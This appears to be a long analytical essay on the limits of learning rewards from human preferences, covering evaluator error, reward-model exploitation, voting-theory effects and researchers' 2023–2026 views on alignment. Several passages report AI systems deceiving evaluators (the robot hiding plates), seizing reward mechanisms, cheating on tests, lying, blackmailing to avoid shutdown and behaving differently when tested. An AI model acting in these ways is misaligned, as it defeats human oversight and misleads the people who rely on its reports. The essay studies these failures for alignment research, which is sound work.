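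Much of this effort went into something like a specification. Contractors rated how trustworthy each reference was and marked how well the sources supported each claim. They then compared the two answers on several points before giving an overall verdict. The instructions gave the most weight to unsupported claims, then to whether the answer addressed the main question, and usually the least to irrelevant material. The critic is right that the RLHF algorithm contains none of these criteria, but a careful team writes them down in plain English and pays people to apply them.

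Even so, the team asked contractors whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, because checking whether answers were true would have been "difficult and subjective". An answer that faithfully cited a mistaken source could therefore do well. The team trained only on the overall verdict and treated "better" and "much better" as the same.

Two contractors agreed 73% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each was right 84% of the time and made mistakes independently, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. Mistakes that all contractors share don't lower the agreement rate, so we can't detect them from it.

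The critic guessed that they both thought most RLHF so far had relied on evaluators with little context, and that such feedback wouldn't be enough for much more capable systems. The researcher disagreed with this description of the evaluators and said that lower-quality feedback was mostly used in experimental work. The researcher saw help from AI models as the main hope for keeping feedback good enough as systems improve. The critic doubted that better feedback would change the basic situation, and thought most ways of improving feedback would help with slightly stronger systems but fail with much stronger ones. The critic considered debate between AI systems real progress, though on a limited part of the problem.

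### Behaviour that only has to look good

Even if the instructions are excellent and evaluators follow them, evaluators can reward only what looks good to them during training, and a policy that looks good in training may be unsafe to pursue without limit.

Casper and colleagues give a fuller formula for feedback that helps to make this precise. Slightly simplified, it is

$$y = f(\mathcal{H}, v(x), c),$$

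where $v(x)$ is what the evaluator gets to see of the behaviour and $c$ is the context of the judgement. Imagine that one table robot carries the plates to the sink and gets the highest possible rating. Another hides them behind the camera, and the two videos look identical. Then $v(x)$ is the same for both, and the evaluator has no basis for rating the second robot lower. If the objective is the evaluator's approval, both policies are optimal. Strict outer alignment requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, so a single pair like this is enough to refute it.

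A second camera would catch this robot, and Casper and colleagues consider a restricted view fixable in practice, since designers can show evaluators everything the policy observes. They are less hopeful about work that is too hard for people to judge even with full information, and about policies that learn to mislead people. Researchers have observed both problems in experiments. Optimization makes them worse whenever misleading the evaluator is easier than doing the task. If hiding plates is quicker than carrying them to the sink, a policy rewarded for speed and a clean-looking table will hide the plates, so some critics say that RLHF directly rewards deception.

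One defender asked how a system trained on human preferences could end up killing everyone, since any half-reasonable supervision would discourage that. A critic replied that supervision would only discourage the system from getting caught.

The defender had a better point about systems that seize control of their reward. A system rewarded only for true statements could still gain by taking over the device that delivers the reward. This can happen with any reward, even a perfect one, so it is no reason to think worse of RLHF than of other kinds of reinforcement learning. The hidden plates are different, because a reward based on where the plates really are would penalize the robot.

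Critics have therefore shown that human approval isn't outer aligned in the strict sense. It may still be outer aligned in the bounded sense, because a particular policy with limited training may never find the behaviour that fools people. The defender expected that people would usually notice such failures and fix them. A critic in the same discussion agreed that in toy experiments the system can't take over its supervision, and can at worst deceive the evaluators with an easier strategy.

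Yudkowsky had warned against taking comfort from results of this kind. In an old comment that critics still quote, he wrote that a reward button works well as long as the machine can't outwit the person pressing it. A more capable machine, he argued, would have a motive to claim that the button had made it moral, and a superintelligent one would turn all available matter into reward-button circuitry. If he is right, good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence that the same objective is safe for a strong one, though the weak system can meet the bounded standard in the meantime.

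### An imperfect copy of the evaluator

Because the policy trains on the reward model's predictions, it can exploit the reward model's errors even when the evaluators make no mistakes. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats a story from Paul Christiano about a language model that OpenAI trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Weddings scored highest, so the model steered every text towards a wedding party. That reward measured sentiment rather than human preferences, but a reward model trained on comparisons can have similar flaws. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without a KL penalty often learn to write nonsense.

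They also ask which problems with RLHF better practice could fix. They call a problem tractable if improved methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Of the 23 problems they list, 13 are tractable and 10 fundamental:

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and biased evaluators | 4, including work too hard for people to judge |
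| Reward model | 1, the cost of checking reward models | 4, including poor generalization from correct labels |
| Policy | 4, including loss of variety in answers | 2, including learning the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training both together | 2, including errors that build up as the policy changes | None |

The second row, where four of the five problems are fundamental, gives the critics' argument the most support. The researchers reason that no finite set of comparisons can perfectly represent an unlimited range of behaviour. A policy may find and exploit the errors in any imperfect reward model.

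Another fundamental problem is that feedback that is quick to give carries little information. Suppose evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives A the higher reward, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain.

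Some of the problems called fundamental can be reduced, and some aren't specific to RLHF. Casper and colleagues call the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems soft, and say that better sampling can and should reduce poor generalization. They describe the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function as a limit on alignment in general. The trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback would also affect any other method that depends on human data. The list is a good reason not to rely on RLHF alone, as they conclude, but it doesn't show that another method would avoid the same problems.

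Developers have since moved away from the plain form of RLHF on the list. DPO still learns from the same kind of comparisons, so it has the same limits from a finite sample. In a later online discussion, one commenter doubted that any leading laboratory still used RLHF in its old form. They mentioned constitutional training, in which an AI system judges answers by written principles, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Both fit the view that RLHF needs help from other methods, but they don't remove the fundamental problems. Casper and colleagues had already noted that AI feedback can't be a complete solution, because someone still has to make sure the AI giving it is aligned.

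Defenders reply that an approximation can be good enough to use. They point out that Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model with RLHF, and people rated it above one trained only to imitate written answers. The reward model's errors evidently hadn't cancelled out the benefit at that level of optimization.

Teams can also limit how hard they optimize. When they trained their largest model with reinforcement learning, the *WebGPT* researchers tried a couple of limits on KL divergence from the starting policy, had people evaluate the results, and stopped at about 12 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At that point a typical sequence of the model's actions was roughly $e^{12}$, or 160,000, times as likely as under the starting policy. So the policy can change a great deal before the team stops, but the judgement about where to stop applies only to that model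 and that reward model. A team that wants to train harder has to ask people again, and those people must still be able to tell when the answers have got worse.

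## The view that preference training is a first step to build on

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on the 2017 experiments, agrees with critics that simple versions of RLHF will run into difficulties and may prove unworkable, but he still thinks it was right to develop the method. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he starts from what he considers the simplest plausible way to align an AI system. People, perhaps with help from other AI systems, evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to act in ways they rate highly. He contrasts this with formally defining human values, or a property such as having little impact on the world.

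He grants that evaluating consequences is hard, and that a system might behave well until it can do serious harm, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. The harm could come too fast for anyone to correct, and it is hard to judge during training how likely this is. More comparisons wouldn't help much, because the system would behave well in all of them.

### Why build the simple version first

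Christiano's main reason for seeing preference training as a first step is that more ambitious proposals need the same parts. These proposals include debate and recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to evaluate work they couldn't judge alone, then train the next system on those evaluations. Both methods learn a reward from an expensive evaluator, so a laboratory that can't get RLHF to work can't test either of them. Christiano considers both plausible for systems mildly more capable than humans.

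He intended from the start to build on preference training. After joining OpenAI in 2017, he planned to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018. He wanted a prototype of iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants, by the end of that year. He says both plans were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

Christiano also thinks researchers had to build a basic version before they could study how it fails. Arguments that RLHF wouldn't fix a speculative problem persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. Such arguments can also mislead the researchers themselves, and Christiano thinks the safety community took weak ones too seriously. For instance, the main benefit of much earlier work on inferring values from indirect evidence was that it needed less data. He expects this approach to reach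 worse conclusions than RLHF about what people want, so there was less reason to pursue it once comparisons proved affordable.

The belief that human feedback was too expensive also left researchers with little interest in what would go wrong if it were cheap enough to use. Christiano has a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano says some of these plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the evaluators, and that engineers can reach them in small steps.

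Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against his early work is that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF, because most of the methods meant to follow it didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and related methods to show interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. This weakens the case for doing the work as early as 2017, though the later methods may still depend on it.

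Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or train a model with deliberately weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the result. With the table robot, they could have an evaluator who sees only one camera's view make all the comparisons, then use a second camera to check whether the robot learned to hide the plates. In his view, RLHF makes such failures easier to produce and study.

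### The whole plan or one part of it

The compendium of RLHF's problems credits David Dalrymple, who writes online as Davidad, with distinguishing two things people may mean when they argue about RLHF. They may mean RLHF as used in ChatGPT, with nothing added, as the whole plan for alignment, or learning from human judgements as one building block of a larger plan. The compendium accepts that the building block might be useful but calls RLHF alone insufficient.

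Evidence against the first claim may not count against the second. A plan that consists only of comparing videos fails when the robot hides plates behind the camera. A plan in which an AI assistant also inspects the room might catch this, and would still train the reward model on comparisons. But the second claim becomes too easy to defend if every method that uses human evaluations counts as an extension of RLHF, because any success with such a method then looks like a success for RLHF. Its defenders need to say which part they would add and which failure it would prevent.

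People who use RLHF often claim less for it than either side of the argument does. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, uses the example of choosing the better of two poems. Nobody has a correct answer for the reward model to recover. Training can make a language model write poems that people tend to prefer without settling what makes a poem good. The chapter separates empirical alignment, meaning good performance on tasks that people can observe, from value alignment, which would have to reflect deeper and often disputed values. In practice, RLHF works on empirical alignment, mostly on style and performance, and the chapter predicts that it will never be fully "solved".

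This fits the view of Christiano, who thinks RLHF is great but that people overestimate how much it changes a system's behaviour compared with the other training methods they would have used. It also makes the polite chatbots that defenders cite weaker evidence, because the practitioners see politeness as largely a matter of style.

### Which research would count

Christiano rejects what he calls a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wants researchers to justify each project by explaining which important failure it helps to address. He is particularly keen on four kinds of work:

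1. **Robustness to rare or untrainable cases.** Sometimes researchers can't train on examples from real use, or need failures to be much rarer than their data can show. If evaluators judge 10,000 answers and a disastrous answer occurs once in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that the data contain even one. Researchers can study this in artificial settings by deliberately using very little data.
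2. **Correct answers that people can't easily check.** This covers subjects where overseers struggle to judge the result and no other feedback on it exists during training. Researchers could give people better tools, or study how well training on checkable subjects carries over to the others.
3. **Clear cases of alignment failure.** Here there are good reasons to believe that a model knows something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else. Obvious untruths can qualify if researchers can show that the model knew better.
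4. **Small-scale versions of the most dangerous failures.** Researchers would create, under controlled conditions, treacherous turns or the main features of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect a different goal.

Teaching the simulated robot its backflip with 450 comparisons instead of 900 would be progress on RLHF, but it wouldn't address any of these four problems. Showing that evaluators with an AI assistant could catch a false proof they had previously approved would address the second. Christiano also supports more direct improvements, such as better feedback and training on inputs chosen to make the system fail. He expects these to make AI systems more useful as well, and only tentatively thinks they do more good than harm.

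### Whether success with weak systems carries over

Preference training is worth pursuing as a first step only if the next steps are possible. Critics object that human feedback may give better results with every new model until the models can outwit their evaluators, as in Yudkowsky's warning about the reward button. Christiano accepts that if the whole approach can't work, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF aren't real.

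His main answer is that almost all the arguments for failure apply only once systems exceed human ability, and it isn't clear how far beyond it they must be. Solving the tractable problems might therefore be enough to align modestly superhuman systems, which could help with the rest. He also thinks it's an open question whether deceptive alignment would appear despite simple countermeasures. In his view, the existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He adds that people may find fundamental improvements to RLHF.

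This view could prove wrong in two ways. Systems could fail severely while they are still weaker than their overseers, and keep failing after the obvious repairs. Or methods such as debate could fail to extend what people can judge by the time people need the help.

Christiano wants to look for the first kind of failure in the laboratory. He expects that systems trained for high reward will sometimes behave well until they can overpower their overseers, then abruptly stop. A weak system with an even weaker overseer might do this while it is still harmless. A commenter sketched such an experiment, in which an agent's environment contains the program that scores it. The program penalises any move that its limited search identifies as a step towards tampering. At first the agent gets its score without tampering, but it eventually learns enough about its surroundings to find and take a route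 to the program that the search doesn't recognise.

The commenter doubted that a repair tested here would work on a dangerous system, which might acquire its abilities in a different way. Christiano replied that it matters most to give the weak system the same motive. He expects future systems to come mostly from gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's networks, so he thinks several such cases would teach researchers enough to generalize.

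That seems reasonable if abilities grow gradually. It is less convincing for the step from failures that somebody can eventually confirm to failures that nobody can, because researchers can learn from the experiment only if they can see that the agent cheated. Systems may also behave differently in experiments. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano himself said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

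### What laboratory researchers said in 2025 and 2026

Evan Hubinger, who was first author on the 2019 paper that defined outer alignment, leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment work for weaknesses. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and says developers haven't really encountered it yet, only "the easy version". People sometimes need AI help with very long records of a model's work, but only because there is so much to read. They can still check whether the behaviour was acceptable and correct it if it wasn't.

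On this view, the current successes of preference training are evidence that it can achieve outer alignment for systems that people can check, but they are almost no evidence about what happens when people can't check them.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he says that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025 he had been nervous, because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying. Most were also willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He says the internal memo he wrote about this "didn't age well".

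His evidence comes mainly from automated auditing. One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the model misbehave. Another system judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. To stop behaviour such as blackmail, the team added example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificially generated data for training reward models. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour in tests fell to essentially zero.

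This somewhat supports using RLHF as one part of a plan, since reward-model data were part of the repair, but Leike doesn't report how much each ingredient contributed. He also calls automated auditing very imperfect. Some models may have behaved better because they recognised the test, though he thinks this explains much less of the improvement than the training does. He warns that making an equally capable malicious version of the model would be fairly easy.

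Leike agrees with Hubinger that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. They disagree about how much of the hard problem people must solve themselves. Leike thinks people's task is to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Alignment researchers should be able to understand what a human-level system does, because they would be judging work in their own field. That system could then work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

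Hubinger supports this plan too, but thinks people still need to work on the hard problem now. Aligning the automated researcher might require solving part of that problem, and there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. Leike and Hubinger both expect automation to come gradually. Leike sees this as a chance to improve safeguards with each model, while Hubinger sees it as a reason to expect that alignment research will still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive.

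A commenter under Leike's post raised another difficulty. Human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes. If closely related models do most of the research, they may share subtle errors of judgement, with no independent group to notice them. Leike's argument depends on people being able to follow the automated work closely enough to catch those errors themselves.

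Other researchers also report good news about current systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks current methods will be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from it. Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* reports that Alex Turner believes technical alignment research is going better than expected, though he shares many of the worries about catastrophe. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept pace with the higher stakes.

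By September 2026, the public statements expressed more concern. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

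The position could also fail if better oversight doesn't arrive in time, and the evidence on this is mixed. Leike says his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he'd hoped.

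Christiano's later assessment is more pessimistic than his 2023 post. In lectures published with an introduction by the interviewer Rob Wiblin as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he calls the available fixes "promising but partial". Wiblin summarizes Christiano's evidence that training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This evidence concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that human comparisons are to blame. But it suggests that some failures appear earlier, and are harder to fix by simple means, than the 2023 timing argument gave reason to hope.

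In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said he thinks that repairing faulty rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. In 2023, he expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous. In the interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Superintelligence that soon would leave little time for that work.

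## Whether preferences determine what was intended

Most plans to build on preference training aim to improve evaluators' judgements, on the assumption that a reward model could learn what people want if those judgements were good enough. To test that assumption, suppose that evaluators see everything that happens and compare an unlimited number of pairs, and that the reward model fits their choices as well as possible.

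### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every clip's total reward doesn't change its predictions. If all clips last 20 moments, then adding one point per moment doesn't affect the fit.

This is harmless for a language model, because the policy only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. It is also harmless for the table robot if every episode lasts equally long. But if an episode ends when the table is clean, one extra point per moment rewards the robot for working slowly, since it gets 50 more points by taking 100 moments instead of 50. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether the reward should include those points.

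*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result there, such as the same best policy.

They then work out what remains open for several kinds of data, assuming that evaluators make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. If evaluators compare clips of every length, down to a single step and even an empty clip, their choices fix the reward for every step that can happen. The empty clip has a reward of zero, so it settles the constant. If evaluators compare only whole episodes, the reward function can still change by what is called potential shaping:

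$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation that is zero once the episode has ended and has the same value at every starting point. If $\Phi$ is 3 while the robot holds a plate and 0 otherwise, then without discounting the robot gains 3 points when it picks up a plate and loses them when it lets go, so every episode has the same total as before. Comparisons of whole episodes can't reveal this change, but it doesn't matter because the best policy is also the same.

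Evaluators who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than perfect ones. Suppose the robot can carry one plate safely, or carry two with an even chance of dropping both. A perfect evaluator always prefers two plates to one and one to none, which doesn't settle whether the gamble is worth taking. If the values of none, one and two are 0, 1 and 3, the gamble averages 1.5 and beats the safe choice, which is worth 1. If they are 0, 2 and 3, the gamble still averages 1.5, but the safe choice is worth 2. Evaluators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer one plate to none 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so their error rate shows how large the gap in value is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies very heavily on errors having precisely this form.

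Ambiguity in a learned reward is more serious when people use the reward in new situations. Comparisons constrain the reward only for steps that can occur in training. If plates in the simulator can't break, a reward function that gives 100 points for smashing one can still fit every comparison, but it would give a robot in a real kitchen an incentive to smash plates.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for demonstrations, which determine at most the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If carrying a stack of plates succeeds half the time in training, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as the reverse. In a kitchen where carrying succeeds 90% of the time, the averages are 9 and 1. Comparisons avoid this because evaluators can judge a clip of a success against a clip of a failure.

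Preference data therefore narrow down what was intended more than demonstrations do, but they can't by themselves establish outer alignment in the strict sense, because the reward for events that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalizes.

### The need for a model of human error

Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. This idea requires an assumption about how choices follow from wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without one.

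They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. A man who always carries his plates to the sink may want clean plates and act sensibly. Or he may want dirty plates and always do the opposite of what would get them, or want nothing and act from habit.

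Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and find that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more instructions, so the explanation that the man wants dirty plates is about as simple as the explanation that he wants clean ones. Blind habit is an even simpler explanation, because the program only has to describe what he does.

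A realistic explanation also has to include a person's particular biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument for the complexity of realistic explanations is mostly qualitative.

Watching the man in more situations wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. The observer also needs assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

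Choosing between clips is also behaviour, and different preferences can produce the same choices. An evaluator who likes backflips and answers honestly gives the same data as one who hates them and always picks the clip he likes less. The Bradley-Terry formula excludes the second evaluator by assuming that people more often choose the option they value more. This assumption seems mild when someone has agreed to pick the better clip and has no reason to lie.

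Learning from demonstrations usually requires a stronger assumption than learning from preferences, because the person has to be nearly as good at doing the task as at judging it. A system that assumed a slow video-game player was playing perfectly would infer that he wanted to react late. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that choices alone determine a goal, but it is only a minor problem for preference training where people can judge well. The problem is harder when they make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't account for.

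### Limited attention

Evaluators can miss an important difference even when they can see all the relevant information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is easy to overlook. If a fluent answer contains a subtle error, evaluators may split evenly between it and a correct answer, and the reward model then learns to score the two equally.

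Xing models the log odds of choosing one option over another (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the evaluator gives the comparison, and $\eta$ is a default preference, such as one for a familiar format. With no default preference, a difference of 4 at an attention of 0.1 gives log odds of 0.4, so the evaluator chooses the better option 60% of the time. A difference of 0.4 at an attention of 1 gives the same result.

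More comparisons would only give a more accurate estimate of $\ell$, because any proposed values for the options fit the choices under some set of defaults. Even with no default and a known attention $\beta$, the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows roughly as $1/\beta^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but the reward fitted to these choices ranks B above A.

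No single set of scores can reproduce these percentages. With one set of scores, the log odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log odds of A over C, but here they add up to 2.4 instead of 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people say which of two language models gave the better answer. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

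This is fair evidence against a single score, though the misfit was small and weakened when ties counted as half a win. It is poor evidence for limited attention in particular because, as Xing notes, pooling different people and prompts could create the same pattern.

Response times might supply some of the missing information. In an older experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One could infer almost nothing about the size of the difference from a single choice, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Laboratories could record these times cheaply. They might not help with subtle errors, because an evaluator who overlooks an error may answer quickly and confidently.

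### How a fitted reward combines disagreement

The people a developer hires as evaluators may not share one set of values. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. About half of the contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34.

Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and the team compares every pair equally often. The shares of comparisons that each answer wins are:

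| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest total when each option's vote shares against its rivals are added up. Ranking options by this total is a voting method called the Borda rule, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

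Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies the theory of voting to AI training, give a short proof. Raising an option's reward raises the number of wins that the formula predicts for it. The fit is best when the predicted wins match the actual wins for every option $y$:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z)}}.$$

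Among options that face the same rivals, the one with more actual wins must therefore have the higher reward. This also explains Xing's reversal, where B's shares add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20.

The result depends on which answers the team includes. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and adding near-copies of C would give B even more easy wins. If the team samples new answers from an improved policy, the ranking can change even if no evaluator has changed their mind.

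The proof also assumes that the reward model can give any score to each answer. Real reward models use one set of parameters for all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order, even when every evaluator agrees which is better, because this improves its fit to other pairs.

### Strength of preference and hidden context

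Choosing B over A isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose the 60% value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. The average value is 9.4 for B and 6 for A. If instead the 60% value B at 1, and the 40% value A at 8 and C at 9, the averages are 4.6 for B and 9.2 for A. Each group makes the same choices in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't determine which answer is better on average.

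Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects evaluators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who is judging or by what standard. No method that relies only on comparisons affected by hidden context can always recover the ranking of options by average value. However, if hidden context merely adds random variation of the same kind to every option, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by average value.

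Their example of failure is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. If 80% of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, then answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though the information would help poor students far more than it would bother the rest.

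The Borda rule also gives evaluators a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. A reward model that fitted these answers perfectly would learn the evaluators' tactic instead of their actual preferences.

### Remedies and what they cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to detect hidden context by training the reward model to predict a range of values for each answer instead of one number. The range should be wide where evaluators' choices conflict. They tested this on data that Anthropic had collected for a chatbot, in which evaluators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two standards, although the reward model had no information about which one applied to each pair. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% of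 the variation in value for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Another version of their method did so 13% of the time when they scored each answer by the low end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This is a useful gain for a small loss of accuracy, though they tested only the reward models' scores and not a chatbot trained on them. Using the low end of the range is also a choice about how to combine people's preferences, since it favours answers that no group strongly dislikes.

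The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers several other remedies:

- **Taking majority votes first.** Many developers already replace each pair's percentages with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This ranks options by how many rivals they beat, a method called the Copeland rule, and in the example it picks A. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one.
- **Giving near-copies less weight.** This makes the learned reward stable when someone adds another version of the same answer. The team first has to decide how to measure similarity between answers, and the result depends on that decision.
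- **Asking for more.** With two comparisons from each evaluator, or choices of the best of three, researchers can in principle work out how preferences vary across the population, and then aim for whatever balance of interests they prefer. This takes more of each person's time, and the proofs need assumptions about the form that preferences take.
- **Dropping the single score.** Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. If majorities go round in a circle, the policy mixes several answers at random. Its worst-case loss in average value is the lowest possible for a rule that sees only one anonymous comparison from each evaluator, but this loss can still be large.
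- **Keeping several reward models.** Each can represent a different group, and the system can then offer several answers or look for a consensus. Somebody has to decide how to divide people into groups and which answer a particular user gets.
- **Personalising the reward.** A system can infer each user's preferences from a few comparisons and what it has learned from other users. This may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

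All of these methods still require a decision about fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so anyone who prefers the first must be applying another principle, such as avoiding large differences between people.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. For the simulated backflip, the researchers who judged the clips presumably agreed on what a good backflip looks like, and they used the learned reward in the same simulator where they had collected the comparisons. The remaining ambiguity is small, and one person's view of an elegant landing is as good a goal as another's.

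Much chatbot training lies in between. When *WebGPT*'s contractors disagreed about which of two answers was better, some had presumably made mistakes and others may have cared about different things. Their choices alone don't show how many were in each group. Treating the disagreement as error is reasonable if the question has a right answer that most careful people would find.

On contested questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, evaluators disagree about the goal itself, and their comparisons don't show how strongly each side feels. Training will still produce a reward function, but how it ranks answers will depend on who the evaluators were, which answers they compared, and which voting rule the fitting method implicitly follows.

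## How much optimization a learned reward withstands

Defenders of learned rewards claim that a policy has to search harder to break one than to break a hand-written formula. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, they sometimes got endless Pong rallies, which are some early evidence of how learned rewards break.

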